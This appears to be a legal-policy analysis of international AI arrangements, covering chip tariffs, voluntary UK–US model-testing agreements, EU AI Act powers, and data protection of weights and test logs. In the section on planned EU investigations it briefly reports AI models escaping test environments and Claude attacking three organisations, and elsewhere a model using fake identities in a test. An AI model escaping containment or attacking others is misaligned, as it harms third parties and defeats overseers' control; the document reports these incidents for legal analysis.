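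The January tariff's exemptions make it look like an export tax. An article on JD Supra describes broad exemptions for chips used in the United States. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips passing through on their way abroad, and the government has to withhold the refund importers can usually claim on goods they re-export. In 1886 the Supreme Court explained that the Constitution forbids duties imposed because goods are going to be exported, but allows taxes that fall on all goods alike. The tariff is fairly close to the kind of duty the Court said was forbidden. The government's best reply is that the duty formally applies on arrival, before any export begins, and that an importer could still decide to sell the chips in the United States.

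A court may never have to choose between these arguments. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest standing because they bear the cost, but if they won, BIS could respond by refusing the licences. A Chinese buyer could argue that the charge raised the prices it pays, but it would have to show that a ruling would lower them. Taxpayers and individual members of Congress normally lack standing in such cases. The best challenger would be a chip company that refused to pay and was willing to lose its Chinese sales. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on either version of the charge.

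## Can joint testing of AI models rest on voluntary agreements?

Voluntary agreements can support joint testing for as long as the US government and a few American developers want it. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until the US had reviewed them, and the testers had no legal way to object. The White House reportedly changed its mind in October. Courts will probably get involved only when a regulator uses a test result to restrict a model, which the European Commission has had the power to do since August 2026.

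### What the agreements require

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing on 1 April 2024. Each had recently set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. According to UKAuthority's *UK and US sign agreement on AI safety testing*, the institutes planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and would explore staff exchanges. In UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), the British minister who signed the memorandum told Parliament what the two sides "intend" to do, which is the usual non-binding wording of such documents. The plan to test a publicly accessible model also gives British testers no right of access to unreleased models.

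Ten institutes and government offices, including those of the European Commission and Kenya, launched the international network that November. Their mission statement, the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes them as technical organisations. Each government largely decides what its institute should do, according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The members later renamed the network at a meeting in San Diego, dropping the word "safety", and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

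Neither text gives anyone access to a company's models. Access comes from separate agreements between institutes and developers. The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Developers have also let the UK institute test models before release, but they have no duty to do so.

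President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), added a larger US review. The director of the NSA decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order does not mention foreign testing institutes.

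The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 covers more subjects than the other texts. Besides the promises on evaluation, developers promise to build ways to shut down models they control, and governments promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels. Signatories also promise to follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the legal force of that promise depends on each country's law.

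The Call's text and list of signatories changed within about a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states and ten companies, and invited more to join. The Dutch copy published the next day added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also called for urgent results on "verification", a word that does not appear in the same sentence of the Canadian copy. Governments could not revise a treaty this easily. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

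| Text | What it requires | How it can end |
|---|---|---|
| UK–US memorandum, 2024 | Nothing enforceable; the institutes plan joint work | Either government stops taking part |
| International network of institutes | Nothing enforceable; members develop methods and run joint tests | A member leaves, or closes its institute |
| Agreements between institutes and developers | Access on terms that are mostly not public | The developer declines to submit its next model |
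| US executive order, June 2026 | Officials must design a review process; developers may ignore it | The president revokes or replaces the order |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Political promises on testing, shutdown and reporting | A signatory stops following it |

American companies have made similar promises at home. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Of the six, only OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the Paris Call.

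### Why these texts rarely reach a court

The memorandum and the Paris Call contain no legal duty that a court could enforce and no official act that it could annul. The June order binds US officials but expressly gives nobody a right to enforce it, so a developer could not sue under it if the government kept a model for 40 days instead of 30. To sue, the developer would have to rely on a separate contract or a law protecting its trade secrets.

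Because the review is voluntary, a developer that refuses it breaks no rule, and one that accepts has little to challenge in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes, however, that the order sets up substantial machinery, including the NSA's classified tests. Another law firm, Taft, expects in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part may become normal in the industry. That could eventually matter in court, because American judges and juries may consider industry practice when deciding whether a company was negligent.

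Voluntary agreements can outlast formal ones. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Testing at the US institute also began under Biden, but it continued after the institute was renamed. The work probably survived because the companies still found it useful and the new administration could redirect it towards national security.

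### Did British testers lose access in June?

The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covered all foreign nationals, but the public record does not show whether the UK institute or any other foreign tester lost access. *Britain cut off from advanced AI after Trump ban* (Galbraith, 2026), published the day after the order, described Britons losing the models but did not mention the institute. The shutdown covered all customers, but a government tester may have had a separate arrangement.

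The institute had access to Mythos 5 at some point. In July it published findings that the model had used fake identities in a cybersecurity test, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). The institute may have run that test before the order arrived on 12 June. If Anthropic followed the order exactly, it must have cut the institute off for at least two weeks, since British officials are foreign nationals and the government announced no exception for them.

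### The September request

The next interruption is much better documented. In early September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a group of American organisations without giving it to the UK institute. The company had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until the US government had tested them.

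A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That is hard to reconcile with the UK institute's earlier record of testing models before release, unless previous American reviews were so quick that nobody noticed them.

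The June order may have suggested this sequence, because it lets the US government see models before "other trusted partners". But the order doesn't let officials forbid a company to share a model with an ally. Anthropic probably complied because it depended on the government's goodwill. The Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's two best models three months earlier, and the company was still in court with the Pentagon.

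The White House request is a more likely reason for Anthropic's decision than a wish to avoid a tester that had published embarrassing findings in July, particularly since Anthropic said at the release that it was working with the US government to give more domestic and foreign partners access. IBTimes UK noted that the company had not linked its decision to the July findings. A voluntary system would still let a developer drop a critical tester without explaining why.

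The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had withdrawn the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). The UK institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Britain had no case to bring in an American court because it had no right to the models, the companies had agreed to the request, and the administration had apparently issued no formal order for a judge to set aside.

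Kenya or Singapore might not have got the same result. Britain has an unusually well-funded institute, close intelligence ties with Washington and a minister who made this a priority. In July a parliamentary committee had already warned that foreign powers could cut off British scientists' access to AI, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

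### When a test result becomes evidence

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission compulsory powers over general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and require access to a model so that it or independent experts can test it. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

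Suppose the UK institute finds that a model helps users design a pathogen, and tells the Commission. The finding does not change the developer's legal position, so an EU court would not hear a challenge to it. If the Commission relies on the finding to restrict the model in Europe, the developer can ask the General Court to annul that decision. The developer would have no trouble with standing, unlike Latombe in the data transfer case, because the Commission would have addressed the decision to it.

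The court would examine the test as part of that case. EU judges give the Commission some freedom on complex technical questions, but they check whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and whether it supports the conclusion. The developer could argue that the testers used an old version of the model, removed safeguards that real users face, or got a result nobody could repeat. Lawyers might then go through the notes of testers who had expected only to write a research report. The Commission could protect itself by repeating the test under its own powers before acting.

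This makes the technical guidance more important legally than the network may have intended. If several institutes use the same method and can reproduce one another's results, a developer will find it harder to persuade a judge that a result was a fluke.

Voluntary testing carries a similar risk for developers in the United States. Anthropic gave the government early access to its new model before the June export order. It is unclear whether anything officials learned from that access contributed to the order, but other developers may still wonder whether giving early access helps them.

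### The planned investigations and the research exemption

The Commission is now preparing to use its new powers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

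Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market, and both companies can say that the models were undergoing tests.

The Commission could reply that developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks that arise from development as well as from use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A weaker reply is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the models attacked real organisations. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and the companies had meant to keep their models inside a closed environment.

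That argument works well for a model already on sale in Europe, because the exclusion only applies before a model reaches the market. The companies have the better argument if the model had not yet been released. EU courts usually read exceptions narrowly, but they would have to read this one very narrowly to find that it doesn't cover testing. The Commission could still investigate whether the developer's general safety procedures, which also protect its released models, were good enough.

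The same limit would affect a future dispute over access. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so it had arguably not put the model on the European market, and the Commission probably could not have compelled the company to allow a test. A developer can therefore avoid European inspection by not selling a model in Europe, though it gives up the revenue from European sales.

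### What testers can legally share

Even when every government wants to cooperate, other laws, most often those protecting trade secrets, restrict what one institute can tell another. Information normally remains a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential, so developers want a signed agreement before they show testers anything about a model's design. US officials can also face prosecution for disclosing a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An institute generally needs the developer's permission to pass design details to a foreign partner. The Paris signatories promise to publish only "non-sensitive" findings, but they don't say who decides what is sensitive.

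Classified findings are harder to share because a developer's consent is not enough. The NSA's new tests are classified. The June order provides for sharing the results with AI developers and researchers, where appropriate, but does not mention foreign governments. Britain has long-standing arrangements for receiving American secrets, but most other members of the network would probably receive less. A country that receives a secret must normally get permission before passing it on.

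Classified evidence is also of limited use to a regulator. In *Kadi II*, a 2013 case about terrorism sanctions, the Court of Justice held that EU authorities must be able to support the reasons for their decision before a judge if the affected person contests them. Judges can examine secret evidence, but if the authority will not produce it, they must decide without it. The Commission could therefore lose a case against a developer if the case relied on a test result that the United States refused to release.

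Export controls may cover the test results themselves. A report explaining how a model helped someone make a controlled chemical or weapon could contain controlled technology, and sending it abroad might require a licence. The rules exempt published information, so a confidential report to an ally can face more restrictions than a public one, though publishing a working recipe would be dangerous. BIS also has an exception for some transfers to friendly governments, which might cover the UK institute. The staff exchanges in the 2024 memorandum raise the same issue, because showing controlled technology to a British official in Washington can be a deemed export.

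If the US government again treated access to a model as an export, British testers might need a licence just to send it a prompt.

Test logs can also contain personal data. A model may repeat names and addresses from its training data, and an agent that breaks into a real system may copy customer records. European data law restricts sending such logs to the US institute, and the Data Privacy Framework does not cover the institute because only companies can join. European public bodies can send data to a foreign authority under a binding agreement. They can also use a non-binding agreement if it gives people enforceable rights and a data protection regulator authorises it, but an ordinary memorandum about testing meets neither condition. Institutes can avoid most of the problem by removing personal data before they share logs, though this takes time and may remove details that explain what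 the model did. US authorities could also use the CLOUD Act to demand logs kept with an American cloud company.

### Is informality worth the risk?

Supporters of informal testing can point to its speed. Developers now release new models every few weeks, and a treaty negotiated over several years would probably define the wrong tests. The network's members have carried out three joint exercises without waiting for parliamentary approval. Developers may also show testers more if they do not expect the results to appear in a lawsuit. The planned EU investigations could weaken that confidence, because they concern incidents that both companies had publicly disclosed.

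Critics reply that tests offer little protection if a developer or the White House can cancel them. Senator Bernie Sanders said the June order did "almost nothing to protect Americans" because it was voluntary, according to King & Spalding. The September request supports this criticism. British testers lost access to a model with powerful hacking abilities when an independent check would have been most useful, and they regained it through lobbying.

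Voluntary agreements suit research on testing methods and tests of public models, because an institute can continue most of that work if a partner leaves. They are a poor basis for access to unreleased models, because only the developer can provide it. A stronger agreement would need a promise from the US government as well as the developer, since a contract with Anthropic alone would not have protected the UK institute from the June export order.

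## Could a European court strike down an AI arrangement on the same grounds?

A European court could strike down an AI arrangement on much the same grounds as the first two data transfer frameworks if the arrangement sends personal data abroad, such as test logs, chatbot prompts or user data stored with an AI company. Those grounds would not apply to an agreement about chips, or about weights from which nobody can extract personal data. There is also little to strike down at present, because the EU has apparently not adopted a binding act to carry out any of the current AI arrangements.

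Schrems won because four conditions were met: EU law protected one of his rights, he could get his case before a court, the court had an EU act to annul, and US law fell short of a standard that EU law set for it.

| Condition | Weight security | Compute access | Shared evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protected right | Data protection, if someone could extract personal data from the weights | Freedom to conduct a business, or property, both easier to restrict | Data protection, if the logs contain prompts or other personal data |
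| A person able to sue | People whose data is in the model, or a developer | A company refused chips under EU or national rules | Any user whose prompts the testers exchange |
| An EU act to annul | None so far | None so far, though the EU plans security requirements for chip buyers | None so far, though an agreement to exchange logs would need one |
| A standard the foreign country can fail | Essential equivalence for personal data, otherwise none | None | Essential equivalence for personal data |

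None of the ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration is an EU member state, so EU courts have no connection to it. The European Commission belongs to the international network of testing institutes, but the network's texts have no legal effect.

Essential equivalence applies to personal data because EU data law restricts transfers to countries that protect the data less well. No similar rule covers chips. The Data Governance Act of 2022 lets the Commission declare that a foreign country's protection of trade secrets is essentially equivalent to the EU's. That power covers only protected data that European public bodies make available for reuse, so it would not extend to a private developer's weights.

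Schrems objected that data was leaving Europe too easily, whereas a weight security arrangement is meant to stop weights from leaking. People worried about their data inside a model would usually want the arrangement to succeed. They would have reason to sue only over a provision that lets weights move, such as permission to store them in a partner country or give them to foreign testers.

### When do weights count as personal data?

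A model can memorise parts of its training data, even though nobody can find a person's name by reading its weights. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites research on this. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of memorised passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, some containing names, phone numbers and email addresses. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce training text, and collected more than 10,000 passages for about $200. Both models are now old, and developers can reduce memorisation by filtering their data and removing duplicates. But the EDPB points out that passing tests against known attacks shows only that a model resists those attacks.

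The EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data used in training from its weights or obtain that data by asking it questions. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. A model trained to imitate a particular person's voice, for example, cannot meet this test.

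The developer has to document its claim. If the regulator cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it may find a breach of the GDPR's accountability rule without extracting anyone's data itself.

Regulators must also consider unintended disclosure of the model, which would include theft. Filters on a model's answers may keep personal data from ordinary users, but they do little to stop someone who holds the weights from extracting it. A developer that keeps its weights on a few secure servers therefore has a stronger case that its model is anonymous than one that sends copies to testers in several countries.

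Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in July 2024, arguing that language models store no personal data because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only the statistical relationships between them. This is a fair description of most of what a model learns, but it is hard to reconcile with the passages researchers have recovered word for word from models. The EDPB's opinion does not bind courts, but a judge would probably start from it because it came later and represents the national regulators collectively.

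### EDPS v SRB

The same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. The Court of Justice (CJEU) confirmed this in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB* (CJEU, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments. It pseudonymised some of the comments, replacing details that identified the writers with codes, and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte. Some of the writers complained that the agency had not told them about this.

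The court held that pseudonymised data is not personal data for everyone in every case. According to Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025), the comments would be personal data for Deloitte if it had the key to the codes or could identify the writers by cross-checking other information. But the agency's duty to inform people depended on whether the agency itself could identify the writers when it collected their comments, not on whether Deloitte could.

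Readers of the judgment disagree about how far it goes. Chiara (2025) argues in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach* that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. The campaign group EDRi argues in *When data relate to us* that pseudonymised data is still personal because someone could identify the people again. EDRi is right about an organisation that keeps the key for identifying them, but the court expressly rejected a general rule that such data is always personal for recipients.

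In November 2025, the Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR. A compromise draft circulated among member states in February 2026 removed it, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026). The draft of 21 May 2026 also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Unless legislators restore it, courts will have to work out the limits of the judgment case by case.

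*EDPS v SRB* suggests that the legal risk of transferring weights depends heavily on who receives them. A cloud company that stores an encrypted file has no realistic way to extract anyone's data from it, but a government testing institute with the decrypted weights and a team skilled at attacking models might well have one. Sending weights to testers is therefore legally riskier than storing them in a foreign data centre, even if the weights are the same.

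### Who can bring a case?

People who challenge an EU act directly in the General Court must normally show that it is of "direct and individual concern" to them, unless it is addressed to them, according to PPC Land's *Europe’s top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*.

Individual concern is harder to show. Since 1963 the Court of Justice has required the act to affect claimants because of something that sets them apart from everyone else, almost as if it had named them. An ordinary chatbot user whose prompts go abroad is in the same position as millions of others. The EU treaties relax this requirement for general acts that are not legislation and need no further measures to take effect. The claimant must still show direct concern and usually has about two months to sue.

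The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P* (2026) clarified the test of direct concern in a case brought by WhatsApp, and also cleared the way for Meta's appeal against its fine. A decision by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) had required the Irish regulator to change its planned measures against WhatsApp, including the fine, which came to €225 million. The General Court held that WhatsApp could only challenge the Irish decision in a national court. The Court of Justice disagreed. It found that the EDPB's decision was of direct concern to WhatsApp because it clearly changed the company's legal position and left the Irish regulator no choice on the points the EDPB had decided.

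A challenge to a future chip arrangement could depend on the same distinction. If an EU act ordered national licensing offices to refuse chips to certain companies, those companies would be directly concerned. If the act only required the offices to consider the risk, the companies would have to challenge the national refusal instead of the act.

The national route that Schrems took is open to more claimants, because they need only meet the national court's own standing rules. But a company that clearly could have sued directly and missed the deadline normally cannot challenge the same act later through a national court.

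EU governments and the European Parliament can challenge EU decisions in court without showing any personal stake. In 2006 the Parliament persuaded the Court of Justice to annul the EU decisions behind an agreement to give American authorities data on airline passengers. The EU had relied on the wrong legal powers, so the court did not need to decide whether the agreement violated privacy. An AI arrangement may therefore be at risk if the Parliament dislikes it, even if no private person can challenge it.

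### Companies refused chips or access

A European company that cannot get American chips because BIS refused a licence has no case in an EU court. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, but not the United States. The company would need a European decision to challenge. It would have one if, for example, the EU adopted security requirements for data centres that buy American chips and a national authority found that the company did not meet them.

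The company could rely on Article 16 of the Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business. This right is weaker than the right to data protection. The Court of Justice accepts a broad range of restrictions on business in the public interest if they are proportionate.

A dispute over Huawei equipment gives a better idea of what such a company could achieve. In 2022 the Estonian telecommunications company Elisa Eesti asked for permission to use Huawei hardware and software in its mobile networks. The authorities considered the equipment a national security risk because they regarded Huawei as a high-risk manufacturer. Elisa Eesti sued, and a court in Tallinn sent questions to the Court of Justice.

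In the CJEU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), Tamara Ćapeta advised the judges that a member state may exclude equipment because of who made it, but not on general suspicion alone. The authorities must assess how the company would use the equipment and what risks would follow, and a court must be able to check that the exclusion is proportionate. Ćapeta also argued that the exclusion restricts how the company uses its property but does not take it away, so the state normally owes no compensation unless the burden is disproportionately heavy. The opinion does not bind the CJEU, which apparently had not ruled by early December 2026.

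National courts can be more generous to companies. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court ordered the Danish state to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million over the removal of its Huawei equipment (Xu, 2026, *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m*). The judges found that the removal had gone beyond regulation.

A company that was refused chips could use the same arguments, particularly if the authorities had relied only on its owner's nationality. But even if it won completely, it would probably get only a new decision or compensation. In the Schrems cases, the defect was in US law and affected every transfer, so the court had to strike down the whole framework. An unfair refusal affects one company, and a court can correct it without striking down the arrangement.

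### Foreign and security policy

The EU treaties generally bar the Court of Justice from reviewing the EU's common foreign and security policy, with two exceptions. The court can review sanctions on particular people or companies, and it can check that the EU has not used its foreign policy powers for something that belongs under its other powers, or the reverse.

According to CEJE, a centre for European legal studies in Geneva, the court has interpreted the limits on its jurisdiction narrowly. In *Rosneft* (2017), it agreed to rule on the validity of sanctions after a Russian oil company challenged them in an English court. In *Bank Refah Kargaran* (2020), it accepted that EU courts could hear an Iranian bank's claim for damages over sanctions. A foreign AI company sanctioned by the EU for stealing weights could therefore sue.

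The most important recent case is *KS and KD*, in which two relatives of people who disappeared or were killed in Kosovo in 1999 complained that an EU mission there had not investigated the crimes properly. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-29/22 P and C-44/22 P* (2024) holds that EU courts may review foreign policy acts that are not directly related to political or strategic choices. The courts could therefore consider how the mission chose its staff and why its human rights panel could not enforce its findings, but not the resources the EU had given the mission or the EU's decision to end the mission's executive powers.

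*How the Court Tries to Deliver Justice* welcomes the result but finds it in tension with the wording of the treaties. In *The Role of the Political Question Doctrine*, Genini compares the result to the American doctrine under which judges leave some political decisions to the other branches of government.

Under this test, an EU decision to join the United States in protecting weights from China would almost certainly be a political or strategic choice. How a joint testing office handles complaints looks more like administration, which a court could review. The distinction is still unclear, and a rule about which countries may receive weights could be either.

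Much of the cooperation would fall under ordinary EU law rather than foreign policy, including the AI Act, the GDPR and the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. The limit on jurisdiction would matter most for a weight security pact that EU governments chose to conclude as a foreign policy measure.

### National security

The treaties also leave national security to each member state, and governments will probably treat most protection of weights as national security. EU law largely does not apply if a French intelligence service guards a laboratory's servers with its own staff, but it does apply if France forbids a company to sell chips or export weights, because that is trade regulation.

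Another pending case deals with this boundary. Lithuania excluded a car supplier and a railway equipment supplier from public contracts over alleged links to foreign threats. In the CJEU's *Opinion of the Advocate General in Joined Cases C-271/25 and C-334/25* (2026), Andrea Biondi advised that member states decide what their security requires but must respect EU law in areas it governs. In his view, authorities need sufficiently recent evidence and must assess each company individually. They may withhold classified details from the company but must tell it the substance of the decision, and the judges must see everything.

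Those rules would make it hard to base a weight security arrangement entirely on shared intelligence, because the country that supplied the intelligence may not want a foreign judge to read it. Even letting the judges read the file may not be enough. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, criticises Hungarian immigration cases in which judges could see the classified evidence but the person concerned could not learn why the state considered them a threat. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has spent seven years fighting that practice, but the criticism draws on a 2013 judgment in which the Court of Justice allowed only strictly necessary limits on the right to a remedy.

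The Danish ministry for public safety said that the Estonian dispute could affect Denmark's telecommunications security law, according to MLex's *Denmark flags EU law fears over Estonian Huawei security dispute* (2026). If the court follows the two Advocates General, member states will keep wide discretion over whom they trust but will have to justify each exclusion.

### A challenge to an exchange of test logs

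Suppose the EU and the United States sign a binding agreement to exchange logs from tests of AI models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, approves it for the EU. To see how a model behaves in ordinary use, a French testing institute runs real prompts that a developer collected from its users. The institute replaces the users' account names with codes, keeps the key, and sends the logs to its US counterpart.

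A user in Lyon, whose prompts to the chatbot describe an illness and mention a small employer, learns from its privacy notice that testers may receive users' conversations. Like Schrems, the user complains to the national data protection authority and then goes to a national court. The French judge asks the Court of Justice whether the Council's decision is valid.

The Council might first argue that the agreement is foreign policy. This argument would probably fail, because the agreement is mainly about testing products and handling personal data. Calling it a security agreement would not help much, since the court can check whether the EU used the right powers.

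The Council could then argue that the coded logs are no longer personal data. They still are for the French institute, which has the key. For the US institute, that depends on whether it could identify the users another way, which free text makes fairly easy. A rare illness and the name of a small employer may be enough to identify someone. *EDPS v SRB* was about the duty to inform people, so it does not settle whether the rules on foreign transfers apply when only the sender can identify someone. The court would probably apply them here, because the US government could compare the prompts with other information it holds.

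The court would next ask whether US protection of the logs is essentially equivalent to the EU's. It has applied the Charter to an international agreement before, in Opinion 1/15, on passenger data sent to Canada. The surveillance problem would be simpler than in the Schrems cases, because US intelligence agencies would not need to compel a company to hand over logs that another part of their own government already had. Europeans might also have no remedy, since the Data Protection Review Court hears complaints about signals intelligence, and it is doubtful that this includes files one government has given another.

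The agreement could survive if it limited use of the logs to testing, kept them from intelligence agencies, required the institutes to delete them after a fixed time, and let Europeans complain to an independent body with power to correct violations. Without such terms, the court would probably declare the Council's decision invalid.

After the judgment, the agreement would still bind the EU under international law until the EU withdrew or agreed with the United States to change the text. In the 2006 passenger data case, the court left one of the annulled decisions in force for four months to give the EU time to end the agreement properly. It might do the same here, although it refused to allow extra time when it struck down Privacy Shield.

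If the case took as long as the Schrems cases, the institutes could keep exchanging logs for years before the judgment. They could avoid most of the risk by writing the prompts themselves. These prompts would be less realistic, but they could test many of the same behaviours without revealing anything about real users.

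## Would a treaty, a statute or better drafting make an arrangement last?

A statute would probably do the most to make an arrangement last, because a US president cannot repeal one alone. A treaty would do less, because presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, and American courts often cannot enforce a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out. On the European side, three agreements on passenger and bank data failed at the first attempt even though they were binding. Their replacements contain clauses that an AI arrangement could borrow, though each has a drawback.

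### Three binding agreements that failed the first time

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying to, from or across its territory to open their reservation records to American officials. The European Commission feared this would conflict with EU data law, so it negotiated an agreement, which took effect in May 2004. The European Parliament challenged the agreement in the Court of Justice, arguing among other things that it violated fundamental rights.

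Two years later, the court annulled both EU decisions behind the agreement without ruling on the question of rights. The Commission had relied on the 1995 data protection directive, which did not cover data processing for public security. Selling a ticket is a commercial activity, but *The Court annuls the Council decision* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2006) explains that airlines were handing over the records for security and law enforcement. Mendez, in *Passenger Name Record Agreement*, linked the case to the EU's "Byzantine pillar structure", which at the time put trade and police cooperation under separate rules.

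The EU and the United States agreed a temporary replacement in October 2006 under the EU's police cooperation powers, then a longer agreement in 2007 and the current one in 2012. The Parliament had almost no say over agreements made under those powers at the time, so winning its case left it with less influence over the next agreement.

The bank data agreement concerned SWIFT, a Belgian company whose network carries payment messages between banks. Since late 2001 the US Treasury had traced terrorist funding using records it subpoenaed from SWIFT's American branch. On 1 January 2010 SWIFT reorganised its servers and stopped keeping much of this data in the United States, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of the Agreement* (2010). On 30 November 2009 EU governments had approved an interim agreement to restore access. Greens/EFA, a party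 group in the European Parliament, pointed out that this was one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament a say.

The Parliament withheld its consent by 378 votes to 196. It had asked for confirmation that the Treasury would not receive large batches of ordinary European payments, according to the European Parliament's *EU/USA agreement* (2010). Negotiators agreed a new text within four months. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union (2010) lets independent overseers, including one appointed by the Commission, examine the Treasury's searches as they happen and block any that seem to break the rules.

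The European Parliament called for the bank agreement to be suspended in 2013, after the Snowden disclosures, but the European Commission kept it going, and it was still in use in 2022. The Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) found that almost half of the leads from all searches went to Europol, the EU's police agency. European governments therefore had their own reasons to keep the agreement.

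The EU and Canada signed a passenger data agreement in 2014, and the Parliament asked the Court of Justice to check it before it took effect. The resulting Opinion 1/15 was the court's first ruling on whether a draft international agreement complied with the Charter. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court declares that the agreement envisaged between the European Union and Canada* (2017), Canada could in principle receive data on every passenger, but the draft allowed transfers of sensitive information, such as data revealing a person's religion or health, without a solid justification. It also let Canada keep the records of people who had left the country and raised no suspicion.

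The new EU-Canada agreement on passenger name records (PNR) bans any use of sensitive data. It also requires a court or an independent body to approve most uses of stored records beyond border checks, and Canada must mask passengers' identities within 30 days. Negotiators finished it in November 2023, according to eucrim's *PNR Agreement with Canada Signed*. The EU completed its side in April 2025, but Canada still had to ratify, according to Wahl's *Council Concluded EU-Canada PNR Agreement*. The agreement had apparently not taken effect a year later.

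| | EU–US passenger data | EU–US bank data | EU–Canada passenger data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 28 May 2004 | 30 November 2009 | 25 June 2014 |
| What stopped it | Court annulled the EU decisions, 30 May 2006 | Parliament refused consent, 11 February 2010 | Court's opinion, 26 July 2017 |
| Defect | Wrong legal powers | Privacy safeguards the Parliament thought too weak | Several provisions broke the Charter |
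| Replacement | Temporary agreement, October 2006 | In force 1 August 2010 | EU approval in April 2025, Canadian ratification still to come |
| Time to replace | Under five months | Under six months | Nearly eight years for the EU's approval alone |

Some repairs probably took much longer than others because only some of the failures stopped the flow of data. The Treasury received nothing under the rejected bank agreement and could not reach the records on SWIFT's European server, so it had a strong reason to make concessions. Airlines apparently kept sending passenger data to Canada throughout, under assurances Canada gave when an earlier arrangement lapsed in 2009. Governments would probably repair a failed AI arrangement quickly only if the failure cut off something the more powerful side wanted.

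An agreement with a known legal weakness can survive for years if nobody brings the right case. After Opinion 1/15, the Dutch member of the European Parliament Sophie in 't Veld said that the EU's agreements with the United States on passenger and bank data could now be challenged too (Corder 2017, *EU court*). In 2021 the Commission acknowledged that the passenger agreement did not fully meet the opinion's standards. No court appears to have struck down either agreement.

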